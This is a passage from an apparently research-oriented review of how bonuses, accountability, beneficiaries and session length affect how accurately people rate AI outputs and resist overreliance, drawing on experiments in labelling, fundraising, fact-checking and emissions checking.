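| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their work pasted text twice as often as those who expected a person to, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help, often from a chatbot. This may be the most useful result for rating work, because a developer who wants independent human judgment might get more of it by telling raters that a person will look at their work.

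The effect on quality is less clear. ChatGPT gave better grades to the captions written for a person, but the graduate students slightly preferred the ones written for ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues base their conclusion that quality fell under AI grading on comparisons of captions of equal length, where both kinds of grader preferred those written for a person. But workers under AI grading wrote longer captions, which earned higher grades partly because they contained more detail. Controlling for length therefore leaves out one thing these workers did better. An employer who wants good captions would care about the overall grades, and the two kinds of grader disagreed on those.

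Workers also said they would be happier about a high score from a person than from ChatGPT (4.41 compared with 4.09 out of 5). This fits the idea that people want approval and value it less from a chatbot. Every group in the experiment had a grader, so it can't show how much either kind of accountability improved the captions compared with none.

### Choosing the rating that is easiest to defend

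People who have to answer for a decision may choose the option that will get them into the least trouble, even if they think another is more likely to be right. For a rater, that depends on which mistakes the developer notices. If a harmful response reaches the public, the developer may trace it back to the rater who approved it, but hardly anyone investigates a harmless response that a rater rejected.

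Suppose a rater expects an amount of blame *M* for missing an error and *F* for rejecting a correct output. If the rater thinks an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, accepting it risks blame worth *pM*, and rejecting it risks blame worth (1 − *p*)*F*. A rater who only wants to avoid blame rejects the output when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing an error brings three times as much blame as a false rejection, the rater rejects anything with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If a false rejection brings three times as much blame as a missed error, perhaps because the rater has to overrule a respected AI system, the rater accepts anything with less than a 75% chance of being wrong. The blame changes only how strict the rater is, which is sensible if the blame for each mistake matches the harm it does.

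Reporting requirements can shift the balance by accident. Many organisations ask people to write a report only when they overrule a system, because going along with it seems to need no explanation. If the effort of writing this report, *R*, weighs as much as the blame for a false rejection, the rule becomes

*p* > (*F* + *R*)/(*F* + *M*),

and the first rater's threshold rises from 25% to 50%. A requirement that was supposed to make raters more careful would lead them to let more errors through. Asking for reports on acceptances and rejections alike would remove the distortion, since the effort would then be the same either way.

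Permanent records can have a similar effect. Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same chest X-rays with made-up AI results, some of them wrong. When the AI wrongly flagged an X-ray, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan in 86.0% of cases if they believed the AI's result would stay on file, and in 80.5% if they believed it would be deleted. The difference was significant, but it comes from only a few readings by six radiologists.

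A radiologist has a reason to agree with an AI's flag that stays on file. If the patient later turns out to have cancer, a lawyer can point out that the AI flagged the scan and the doctor dismissed it. Raters of AI outputs rarely face lawsuits, but many know that the developer's software logs all their disagreements with an AI assistant. If a disagreement that proves wrong counts against them and a mistake they share with the assistant doesn't, agreeing is safer.

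## Rating for someone who will rely on the result

Raters may also care about people who have no power to reward or blame them. Suppose a rater checks a chatbot's reply to a patient who asked whether two medicines are safe to take together. The developer could tell the rater that this work makes medical chatbots safer, that a nurse will use the rating to decide whether the patient gets the reply, or that the nurse will phone afterwards to ask for the reasons behind the rating. Each message gives the rater some responsibility for someone else, but the messages could affect the rater in different ways.

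| What the rater learns | What it could change | What a test must hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| The work has a purpose | Effort, including how long the rater keeps working | Information about the task, thanks, whether anyone checks the work |
| Someone will use the rating (the adviser role) | Which sources the rater looks for, how much doubt leads to a rejection | The purpose, who decides in the end, what happens to rejected outputs |
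| The rater must explain the rating to that person | Effort, the search for convincing arguments | Who uses the rating and for what |

Most of the evidence comes from people who labelled images, raised money or chose presents, so it applies only indirectly to people rating AI outputs.

### Labelling tumour cells

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers on Mechanical Turk to mark objects in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were marking cancerous tumour cells for researchers who had more images than they could label. Another group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group got the same neutral instructions and a warning that nobody would record their work.

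Every worker earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop at any time. Each image contained 90 cells in known positions, so the researchers could measure quality as the share of cells that a worker marked close to the centre.

| Result | Work discarded | No purpose given | Tumour cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 72.3% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
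| Labelled five or more | 34.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Cells marked within five pixels | 88.3% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Cells marked within two pixels | 61.4% | 65.1% | 67.6% |

The purpose clearly increased the amount of work, but its effect on quality depends on how we average the results. The last two rows average over workers, and on the two-pixel measure the tumour group scores 2.5 percentage points higher than the group without a purpose, a difference that would be significant on an ordinary test. Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis instead gives each image equal weight. The gain is then only 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and they conclude that quality didn't significantly change. The two results probably differ partly because the purpose kept people working for longer, and workers were about 14 points less accurate once they had labelled more than ten images.

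The average over images matters more for a developer who pays by the rating, because the people who produce many ratings also produce most of the dataset. A rater who wants to help cancer research can reasonably think the best way is to label more images. A developer who wants fewer and better ratings would also have to explain that to the raters.

Discarding the work lowered two-pixel quality by 7.2 points in the main analysis, a highly significant drop. The lack of checking could explain this drop just as well as the lack of purpose could, because workers who know that nobody will record their labels also know that nobody will check them, as Chandler and Kapelner point out. In a survey afterwards, the workers whose labels were discarded also didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than the group without a purpose did.

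Another limitation is that the quality measure counts the cells workers found but ignores clicks on things that weren't cells. It therefore resembles an error detection rate without a false rejection rate. A worker who thought of cancer patients and clicked on every doubtful spot would not get a lower score for the wrong clicks.

### Meeting the people who benefit

In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell et al., 2007), fundraising callers briefly met someone who had benefited from the money they raised. They then spent 142% more time on the phone and raised 171% more money. Callers who only read a letter from the same person didn't significantly improve.

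These effects are very large, but they are mostly on quantity. If phone time rose to 2.42 times its earlier level and donations to 2.71 times, the callers raised only about 12% more per minute. Extra hours bring in extra money fairly reliably for a fundraiser, but a rater who spends twice as long on a reply about medicines may still miss the error, as many of the people offered accuracy bonuses did. Grant and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments with an editing task, which is closer to rating because editors look for mistakes. The main result they report is again about how long people kept working.

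The letter's failure is discouraging for developers because most online raters will only ever read about the people they help, but written messages have worked elsewhere. In *The significance of task significance* (2008), Grant reported that fundraising callers who received an intervention emphasising the importance of their work performed better than two other groups and better than they had before.

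A single sentence can change what professionals do. In *It's not all about me*, Grant and David Hofmann compared signs about hand hygiene in a hospital. According to Scientific American's *Campaign Aimed at Patient Health Ups Doc Hand Washing*, they put signs at 66 soap and gel dispensers and measured how much staff used over two weeks. A sign about protecting patients worked better than one about protecting oneself. Doctors already know how to wash their hands and only need to remember and make the effort, so this is good evidence that concern for others increases effort, but it doesn't show that such concern improves judgment.

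### A proposal to tell raters why their work matters

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, thought people who rate AI summaries might overlook errors because they lack motivation, for instance when payment per summary puts them under time pressure. They suggested telling raters that they make an important contribution to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

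Hagendorff and Fabi based this suggestion on an experiment by Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) and didn't test it themselves. Rogstadius and colleagues, who also used Mechanical Turk, reported better work from people who believed they were helping others. Their result is more encouraging than Chandler and Kapelner's, but it also comes from labelling images.

Some raters of AI outputs have already received such a message, including Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers and the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study, but neither study had a comparison group without it.

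The effect could also depend on how developers organise the work. Chandler and Kapelner's workers could put extra effort into labelling more images. Raters with a fixed number of outputs and no time limit can only put it into checking each one more carefully, so giving them a purpose might improve their accuracy more. It might equally have no effect if they lack the knowledge to find the remaining errors.

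### How advisers search for information

*Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place* (Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2005) tested whether having a particular person to think about, as an adviser does, changes how people look for information. The study looked for confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues also suspected in their freelancers.

In the first experiment, 61 students in Munich chose between a bottle of champagne and a lottery ticket. Some chose for themselves. Others interviewed another student, the "client", for a few minutes and then tried to pick the present the client would prefer. Half of these advisers made a recommendation the client could ignore, and the other half made a choice the client had to accept. Advisers who matched the client's preference won both presents for themselves.

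After making a preliminary choice, everyone saw the titles of 16 short texts and picked the ones they wanted to read. Eight of the texts supported whichever present they had chosen, and eight counted against it. The second experiment, with 60 other students, used only advisers and replaced the champagne with wine. It also varied whether advisers expected to meet the client again and explain themselves.

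| Role | Supporting texts | Conflicting texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Decides for self | 3.97 | 0.97 | +3.00 |
| Recommends, will meet client | 3.29 | 1.71 | +1.57 |
| Decides for client, will meet client | 5.13 | 0.94 | +4.19 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Recommends, will meet client | 2.20 | 1.27 | +0.93 |
| Decides for client, will meet client | 3.60 | 1.47 | +2.13 |
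| Recommends, won't meet client | 3.20 | 1.67 | +1.53 |
| Decides for client, won't meet client | 1.60 | 2.80 | −1.20 |

In the first experiment, students who made a recommendation searched in a more balanced way than students who chose for themselves, as Jonas and Frey had found earlier. Students who chose for the client were the most one-sided, though the difference between them and students who chose for themselves wasn't quite significant.

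A developer could easily make a rater's judgment either advisory or binding. It is advisory if a specialist makes the final decision, and binding if the software automatically blocks every output the rater rejects. Based on these results, raters who only advise might look harder for evidence against their first impression.

### Explaining a rating to the person who uses it

The second experiment suggests that having to face the client causes much of the problem. Students who decided for a client they would meet again mostly looked for supporting information. Students who also decided for a client but would never see them looked for more conflicting than supporting information, the only group in either experiment to do so. They read slightly fewer texts in total (4.40 compared with 5.07), so they seem to have directed their effort differently rather than worked harder.

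Jonas and colleagues attribute this to impression motivation, the wish to look good to someone. An adviser who has to defend a choice needs arguments for it, and reading about its disadvantages doesn't provide any. Without that need, the adviser can concentrate on avoiding a mistake that the client has to live with. To check this, they asked 78 other students to imagine one of the four situations. Those who imagined making a binding choice and explaining it to the client cared most about making a good impression, and those who imagined making it without explaining it cared least.

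A rater could do the same with an AI output. Someone who initially thinks the reply about medicines is correct, and expects a call from the nurse, might collect three websites that agree with it and never search for known dangers of the combination. It probably matters that the rater has already formed a view, as it does with other kinds of accountability.

Patients and clients may also be a less useful audience than supervisors. They want a correct answer, but they often can't tell good reasoning from bad, and a rater can often guess what they hope to hear. Jonas and colleagues suggest making advisers account for which sources they consulted and which they ignored, so that a one-sided search would no longer help them defend their advice. In an earlier study they describe, students acting as travel agents passed on mostly the information that supported their own recommendation. A rater's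 explanation to a nurse could be one-sided in the same way, even if the rater's search was balanced.

None of this shows that advisers made better choices. No student in the first experiment changed their mind after reading the texts, and only five of the 60 did in the second, so the search had almost no chance to improve their choices. Of the 27 advisers in the first experiment with usable records, 16 picked the present the client wanted, only a few more than expected by chance. Which present someone prefers is also a matter of taste, and each group of advisers had only 14 to 16 people.

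A later study, *Choosing for others and its relation to information search*, found that people consider more options, and more details of each, when they choose for someone else. This supports the idea that acting for another person broadens the search, but it isn't a replication of Jonas and colleagues' result, which concerned whether people look for evidence against their own view.

### Following AI advice at someone else's expense

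Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that people playing a game with real money often followed AI advice to their own and others' disadvantage. This suggests that concern for others may not be enough to make people reluctant to follow doubtful AI advice when someone else would bear the loss.

*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, describes the design, a version of the trust game, which economists use to study cooperation. The first player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a second player, in which case it triples. The second player then either keeps everything or returns half. Players get a new partner every round, and in one round the first player sees advice based on that partner's past decisions. The advice appears to come from either an expert or an AI,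 and a control group gets none.

Suppose the first player starts with £10. If they keep it, their partner gets nothing from the exchange. If they hand it to a partner who shares, each of them gets £15. Wrongly advising the player to keep the money therefore costs the player £5 and the partner £15. Wrongly advising the player to trust a selfish partner costs the player £10 but gives the partner £30. Only the first mistake hurts the partner, who loses more from it than the player does.

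Klingbeil and colleagues report that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to overrely on it, following it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This differs slightly from accepting a wrong answer, because nobody can know for certain what a partner will do, so advice that seems wrong may turn out well. But following it often did not turn out well, and it left the partner worse off too.

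So having another person's money at stake doesn't reliably prevent overreliance. This design can't show whether it reduces overreliance, because it compares sources of advice. Testing that would require comparing people whose decision affects a partner with people who make the same decision alone. Players also had their own money at risk, and many may have seen the partner as an opponent. A rater who checks replies for patients has no such conflict of interest.

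The finding about AI advice may also depend on the details of the game. In a bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) used a simplified version with 71 participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They followed advice from ChatGPT about as often as advice that seemed to come from another participant (p = .55). This is weak evidence against the original result, because the sample was smaller than the 104 people Voorter had calculated were needed, and the human adviser was a fellow player, not an expert.

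### Checking AI replies for real patients

Doctors and nurses who check AI-drafted replies to patients do almost the same task as the rater in the opening example, and they know that a real person will read the result. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of such drafts. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't consistently save time.

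Frequent editing suggests that clinicians read the drafts, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught. Researchers often measured how much text clinicians changed, and a clinician can rewrite an unfriendly opening sentence but miss a wrong dose.

These studies also can't isolate the effect of judging a reply meant for a real patient. Drafts in the live trials were for real patients, whereas professionals in the simulations judged replies that nobody was waiting for. For example, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulation in which 49 healthcare professionals evaluated ten replies from GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Comparing their judgments with those from a live trial would mix the effect of a real patient with the effects of different workloads, software and drafts.

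*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. Participants in such tasks usually know that nobody depends on their answers, so they may be less careful than people at work.

Another idea is to involve the patient. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reports Herrmann and colleagues' suggestion that patients could act as "coreasoners" when doctors use AI to look for skin cancer, which might prompt the doctors to examine the AI's output more critically. A patient can add information, such as whether a mole has changed shape. However, Jonas and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis to the patient may look for reasons to stand by it. The effect may depend on whether the patient joins in before the doctor has formed a view.

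### Caution without better detection

Responsibility for a patient, like an expert title, might simply make raters stricter. Suppose a rater checks 200 AI replies, 20 of which are wrong. Before hearing about the patients, the rater catches 12 of the errors and rejects 18 correct replies. Afterwards, the rater catches 15 errors but rejects 36 correct ones.

Patients now get three fewer wrong replies, but the rater has also held back 18 more correct ones. If a doctor reviews every rejected reply and each takes five minutes, the 21 extra rejections add an hour and three quarters of work. That time is well spent if a wrong reply could put someone in hospital, but not if the errors are trivial. If nobody reviews the rejected replies, 18 more patients wait even though their replies were correct.

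Concern for others could also make a rater more lenient. A rater will reject doubtful replies when picturing a patient harmed by bad advice, but may approve them when picturing a worried patient waiting for an answer. The developer's description of the person who will rely on the result could therefore make the rater either stricter or more lenient.

This isn't necessarily bad, because raters who know that a nurse reviews every rejected reply, and that approved replies go straight to patients, can weigh the harm of each mistake and choose a more suitable standard. But they could do this because they know more about the consequences, even if they don't care more about the patient. An experiment on the adviser role would have to give both groups the same information about what happens to rejected outputs. Otherwise, it couldn't separate the effect of concern for the patient from the effect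 of understanding the job better.

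## How long the effects last

A rater who has just heard that a patient is waiting for a chatbot's reply may check it carefully, but barely glance at the two-hundredth reply of the day. Developers collect ratings for weeks or months, so they need to know how much a bonus, a title or a warning still affects raters by the end of a session, in later sessions, and after it is withdrawn.

Most experiments on motivation cover only the beginning of a session. Le and Kunz's participants, for example, each judged one to four AI outputs. None of the experiments on titles, accountability or beneficiaries described so far followed raters of AI outputs for weeks. Most of the evidence on how long effects last comes from people who classified biographies with AI advice, typed book details into a database or labelled pictures in pairs. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers rated AI outputs over several rounds,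 but this is evidence about practice and AI assistance, not motivation.

### Why an effect might wear off

An effect could wear off because raters get tired, get used to the bonus or message (habituation), or come to trust an AI that is usually right, or because errors are so rare that checking seems pointless.

| Cause | What changes for the rater | What should bring the effect back |
|---|---|---|
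| Fatigue | Careful checking takes more effort | Rest |
| Habituation | The bonus or message no longer seems special | A new bonus or message |
| Growing trust | The rater expects the next output to be right too | Learning that the AI made a mistake |
| Rare errors | Checking almost never finds anything | More errors to find |

The last column suggests a rough test for fatigue. If raters are careful again after a night's sleep, fatigue was probably the cause, but longer breaks won't help much if they are still careless.

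### Fifty tasks in one sitting or ten

Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tried a version of this test on people using AI advice. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five, after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI was wrong once in every block of five biographies. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one sitting, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In half of the conditions, participants also saw highlights on the words behind the AI's prediction.

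As the tasks went on, the time people spent per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10 in the single sitting, and from about 51 seconds to 26 in the short sessions, according to the researchers' fitted lines. In most conditions, people also spotted fewer of the AI's mistakes. In the single sitting, the share who agreed with a wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Practice could explain the faster work, but it should also have helped people spot mistakes.

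Splitting the tasks into ten short sessions didn't clearly reduce overreliance. When people saw the highlighted words, overreliance rose as fast across the short sessions as it did in a single sitting. Without the highlighted words, it fell slightly across the short sessions. Averaged over all 50 tasks, overreliance did not differ significantly between one sitting and ten (p = .21). This is some evidence against fatigue as the cause, but the participants with ten sessions complained about having so many, so they may have been as fed up as those with one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people may come to trust an AI over time, however the tasks are spread out.

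The rise is less certain than its p-value of .001 suggests, because each point on the fitted lines averages about a dozen people and the same people contribute to all ten points. All participants were offered the same small incentive, an extra €5 voucher for the most accurate, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have slowed the decline.

### When errors are rare

One wrong answer in five is a much higher error rate than many raters see. If 2% of outputs are wrong, there is a 57% chance that a rater will see no errors in a session of 28. To observe one rater's response to 50 errors, researchers would need about 2,500 outputs, or 100 hours of work at 25 outputs an hour. Experimenters therefore add many more errors, but this removes one of the main reasons raters stop checking, which is that they rarely find any.

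A rater who learns from experience can reasonably lose interest in checking. Suppose a rater starts out expecting 1 output in 10 to be wrong, and holds this view as firmly as if it came from 10 earlier outputs. After 50 correct outputs in a row, the rater's estimate falls to 1 in 60. If a reward for catching an error just made checking worthwhile at 1 error in 10, it would now have to be six times as large. A title or a message about patients that makes the rater care more about errors would also do less to motivate checking as the rater comes to expect fewer of them.

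Raters can also underestimate how common errors are, because someone who misses an error and gets no feedback will remember the output as correct. They then have less reason to check, so they miss more errors. Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, could interrupt this process if the developer told raters which ones they missed.

### A pay rise that worked for ninety minutes

The best-known evidence that motivation fades comes from ordinary paid work without AI. For *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) hired 19 students for six hours to enter a library's books into a database. The posters promised $12 an hour, but after explaining the task, the researchers told nine of the students that they would get $20. The students worked alone and didn't know they were in an experiment. They knew the job was a one-off, so they had no reason to work harder to get hired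 again.

| Period | Books entered at $20 | Books entered at $12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 minutes | 51.7 | 40.7 | 11.0 |
| Second 90 minutes | 44.9 | 40.5 | 4.4 |
| Third 90 minutes | 41.7 | 41.2 | 0.5 |
| Last 90 minutes | 40.3 | 39.6 | 0.7 |

The gap in the first 90 minutes is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only whether higher pay increases effort. The evidence that the effect fades is stronger. Eight of the nine students paid $20 entered fewer books in the last period than in the first, and the ninth entered the same number. Of the ten paid $12, five slowed down and five sped up. Over the whole day, the better-paid students entered about 10% more books for 67% more pay, which raised the cost of each book from 44 to 67 cents.

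Gneezy and List found a similar pattern among 23 students collecting donations door to door. Before lunch, those who were unexpectedly paid $20 an hour instead of $10 collected $11.00 an hour, compared with $6.40 for the others. After lunch, the figures were $7.03 and $6.63. Thirteen of the students worked again the next morning, when they were rested, and the advantage didn't return. The nine better-paid students collected about $6.50 an hour and the other four nearly $8.50, a difference that wasn't significant.

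Gneezy and List take this as evidence against exhaustion. They favor a form of habituation, in which people first compare the new wage with the one they expected but soon treat it as normal. With only 13 people on the second morning, the evidence is suggestive at best.

These experiments measured how much work people did, not how accurate it was. The pay rise was also a gift, which the students kept regardless of how they worked. The effect of an accuracy bonus might last longer, because every new rating is another chance to earn it. The gift is more like an expert title or a message about the value of the work, which a rater typically receives once, at the start, with no further consequences. If the effects of titles and messages also fade within a few hours, most of the experiments that test them would be too short to show it.

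### How a short study can mislead

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a message to raters improves their accuracy by 6 percentage points at first, and this gain halves every 20 items. If *G* is the initial gain and *h* is the number of items over which it halves, the average gain over the first *N* items is

*G* × *h* / (*N* × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*N*/*h*)).

| Items rated | Average gain in accuracy | Extra correct ratings in total |
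|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3.8 points | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.7 points | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.9 points | 1.7 |
| 400 | 0.4 points | 1.7 |

People in the first DeepMind round made about 25 ratings an hour, a pace at which 28 items take a little over an hour and 200 take a working day. A study that stopped after 28 items would report a gain more than four times the average for the day. The message would add fewer than two correct ratings per person in total, however long people worked. The assumed fading isn't extreme. At this pace 20 items take 48 minutes, and the gap between the library workers more than halved from one 90-minute period to the next.

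The long-term effect depends largely on whether the gain returns after it fades. If it returned in full each morning and raters judged only 28 items a day, the average gain would stay at 3.8 points. To test whether the gain returns, experiments would have to follow the same raters over several days.

A short study can also underestimate an effect. Suppose all raters catch 60% of errors at the start of the day. By the end, fatigue lowers this to 30% for raters who don't expect questions from a supervisor, but only to 50% for those who do. Accountability then makes no difference at first, but a difference of 20 percentage points by the end of the day. Researchers who tested only the first hour might conclude that accountability doesn't work.

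### Fact-checkers who improved with practice

The DeepMind study is useful here because Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters in several rounds. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters. The hard sentences are the 280 on which the AI was least confident.

| Round and condition | All sentences | Hard sentences |
|---|---|---|
| First, no assistant | 75.1% | not reported for individuals |
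| Second, no assistant | not tested | 67.3% |
| Second, search results and quotations | not tested | 73.3% |
| Repeat of the second, search results and quotations | not tested | 75.1% |
| Third, no assistant | 82.7% | 74.1% |
| Third, full assistant with verdicts and confidence | not reported for individuals | 70.0% |

By the third round, unassisted raters were about as accurate as raters with search results and quotations had been in the second, and the same help made no significant difference. The full assistant, which also showed its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate (p = .004). Perhaps practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the assistant's searches added little, but its conclusions could still mislead them.

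These results concern assistance rather than motivation, but they matter for anyone testing an incentive over time. Unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences rose by nearly 7 points between rounds, compared with a non-significant 1.6 points from the accuracy bonus. A developer who introduced a bonus in the third round and compared that round's results with the second's could easily credit the bonus with the whole improvement.

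The improvement may not be due to practice alone. Jain and colleagues compared the average accuracy of whoever took part in each round rather than tracking individuals, so the average may have risen partly because weaker or less interested raters dropped out. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks in the meantime. The results don't show how accuracy changes late in a session, because the analysis of the first and third rounds used only each participant's first 28 ratings.

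### After the partner has gone

*Working in Pairs* (2018) comes closer to testing what effect remains after a social influence ends. Ho and Yin hired workers on Mechanical Turk to tell two breeds of dog apart, read number plates or transcribe short recordings. Each worker did six tasks. On two of them, the worker answered alone, then spent two minutes in a chat room with a partner who had done the same task. The partners explained their answers to each other and could then change them. One group did these two tasks first, and the other did them last.

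Discussion significantly reduced errors on all three kinds of task. Most of the benefit came from the conversation itself, but expecting to explain an answer to a partner, a mild form of accountability, had some effect beforehand. Workers who expected a discussion spent 21.4 seconds on a dog photo, compared with 16.3 for those who didn't, but their first answers weren't significantly better. On the recordings, their first answers contained significantly fewer errors (p = .01).

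Everyone did the third and fourth tasks alone. Workers who had just finished two discussions did no better on these than workers who hadn't had any. Everyone could still earn 10 cents for each correct answer, so the only change for workers who had had discussions was that they no longer had a partner. Any extra care the partner had prompted seems to have disappeared almost immediately or been too small to detect.

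Ho and Yin then tested when the benefit would last. Workers compared two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as protein. Discussion improved their later independent work when an expert also explained the right answer and the later tasks involved the same idea (p = .019), but not when only one of these conditions was met. In a follow-up with 494 workers, everyone got the expert explanation but only half had a discussion first. Those who had the discussion made errors on 27.3% of the later tasks and the others on 22.7%, so discussion didn't reduce errors, and the earlier improvement probably came from the explanation.

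One pair of workers, for instance, might agree that peanut butter has more protein than banana, but they still wouldn't know how peanut butter compares with cream cheese. The expert explained that nuts in general are a good source of protein, which workers could use again. Knowledge like this can outlast the intervention, but people need a continuing reason to make extra effort, and a bonus or a supervisor gives them one only while it is there. However, Ho and Yin note that two discussions may be too few for people to learn much from each other, and it isn't clear from their experiments what would happen after weeks of working in pairs.

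Withdrawing a bonus could even leave raters less motivated than they were before it. Gneezy and List describe Bewley's research on business executives, who worried that pay cuts would damage morale and later performance, though this is evidence of managers' beliefs rather than a measurement of effort. But if workers start to treat higher pay as normal within a day, as the library experiment suggests, raters could see the end of a month-long bonus as a pay cut, even if their hourly wage never changed.

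## How effects differ between groups of raters

Most participants in experiments so far were students or online workers. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge outputs in their own fields, and a bonus or a supervisor's questions may affect them differently. Groups can differ in how much room they have to improve, whether they already feel a professional duty to check, why they take part, and what they think of AI beforehand.

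### Pilots who already had to answer for their work

The first sign that accountability affects groups differently comes from research on cockpit automation, not on rating AI outputs. Making students accountable reduced their automation bias errors, but making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors.

Professional duty could explain the result. An airline pilot answers to passengers, an employer and a regulator every working day, so an experimenter's questions add little accountability. The 80 undergraduates in Skitka's cockpit experiment took part to fulfil a course requirement, and nobody depended on their flying. Having to explain themselves could give people like them their first good reason to be careful.

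If this explanation is right, the effect depends on the task as well as the person. A doctor who checks AI-drafted replies to her own patients already has strong reasons to find the errors. She might be less careful when she rates anonymous chatbot answers for a developer, so accountability could make more difference there.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. The same was true of students.

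This second finding is only a correlation. Careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with, or pilots who had just caught an error might be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. The pilots' accounts weren't fully reliable either, since they tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there.

These experiments also don't show that accountability works on students but not on pilots. An effect can easily be significant in one group but not the other when its true size is the same in both, especially if one group is small. To show that the groups respond differently, researchers have to compare the two effects with each other.

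### More accurate raters and more responsive ones

Groups of raters can differ in how accurate they are or in how much an intervention changes their accuracy. For example, a developer might offer the same bonus to online workers and to specialists.

| Group | Errors caught without bonus | Errors caught with bonus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Specialists | 88% | 91% | 3 points |

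The specialists are better raters with or without the bonus. A study that offered everyone the bonus would find them 21 points ahead, which is useful for deciding whom to hire, but it would not show that the bonus helps the online workers more. To find that, researchers need to measure each group's accuracy with and without the bonus and compare the gains, which here differ by 7 points.

Whether the groups respond differently also depends on how we measure the gain. With the bonus, the online workers went from missing 40 errors in 100 to missing 30, and the specialists went from 12 to 9. Each group therefore found a quarter of the errors it used to miss, so the bonus may have motivated both equally. For a developer who wants to remove as many errors as possible, the gain in percentage points is still the relevant measure.

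A group that misses more errors won't necessarily improve more when offered a bonus. If the online workers miss 40 errors because they don't understand the subject, trying harder may help them find hardly any of those. The specialists could then gain more from the same bonus, because the few errors they miss are slips they would catch on a second look.

### What attitudes to AI predict

The largest experiment on this question is also close to real rating work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US residents on Prolific to check ten values for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the values by hand, imitating the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Experts had already established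 the right answers.

The researchers varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's.
- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra 75p, on top of £1.95 for the task.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven values, of which four were wrong.

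Participants who knew about the bonus were no more accurate than those who didn't. They rejected slightly more values, including correct ones. The sample was large enough that an accuracy gain of 3 percentage points or more would very probably have shown up, since a difference of 2 points between two other conditions was statistically significant.

The bonus was a weak incentive, though. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5p, about 4% of the fixed payment, and many participants may have thought they had no chance. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already trying as hard as they could. Some sent messages saying they found the work motivating, and many spent longer on each screen than the researchers had expected.

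Having to enter a correction made people reject fewer values, so they missed more errors but made fewer false rejections. Accuracy was 68% among people who had to enter corrections and 66% in the other group. We would expect fewer rejections when overruling an AI takes more work than agreeing with it. Whether the first three values were right or wrong made no significant difference to the later ratings.

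A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer of the wrong values. This remained true after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

The link with attitudes comes only from the 1,230 participants (44%) who had answered the attitude questions and were willing to return for a second study. Beck and colleagues had invited 3,187 people who had completed the survey, but too few returned for the task, so they recruited the rest from Prolific without surveying them. The unsurveyed workers, whom Beck and colleagues regard as typical of the people a developer would normally hire, were about as accurate as the surveyed participants who liked AI more.

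It may also reflect strictness rather than skill. People with negative attitudes rejected more correct values as well as more wrong ones, and four of the seven scored values were wrong. Being quick to reject raises accuracy on such a test, but not on outputs from a system that is usually right. A developer who hired only people who dislike AI because of this study could therefore get less accurate ratings.

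Beck and colleagues are more cautious and recommend a varied group of raters whose attitudes the developer has measured. They also worry that AI researchers who evaluate AI systems themselves may miss errors because they probably think well of AI. This concern is reasonable, but the experiment didn't include AI researchers as a group.

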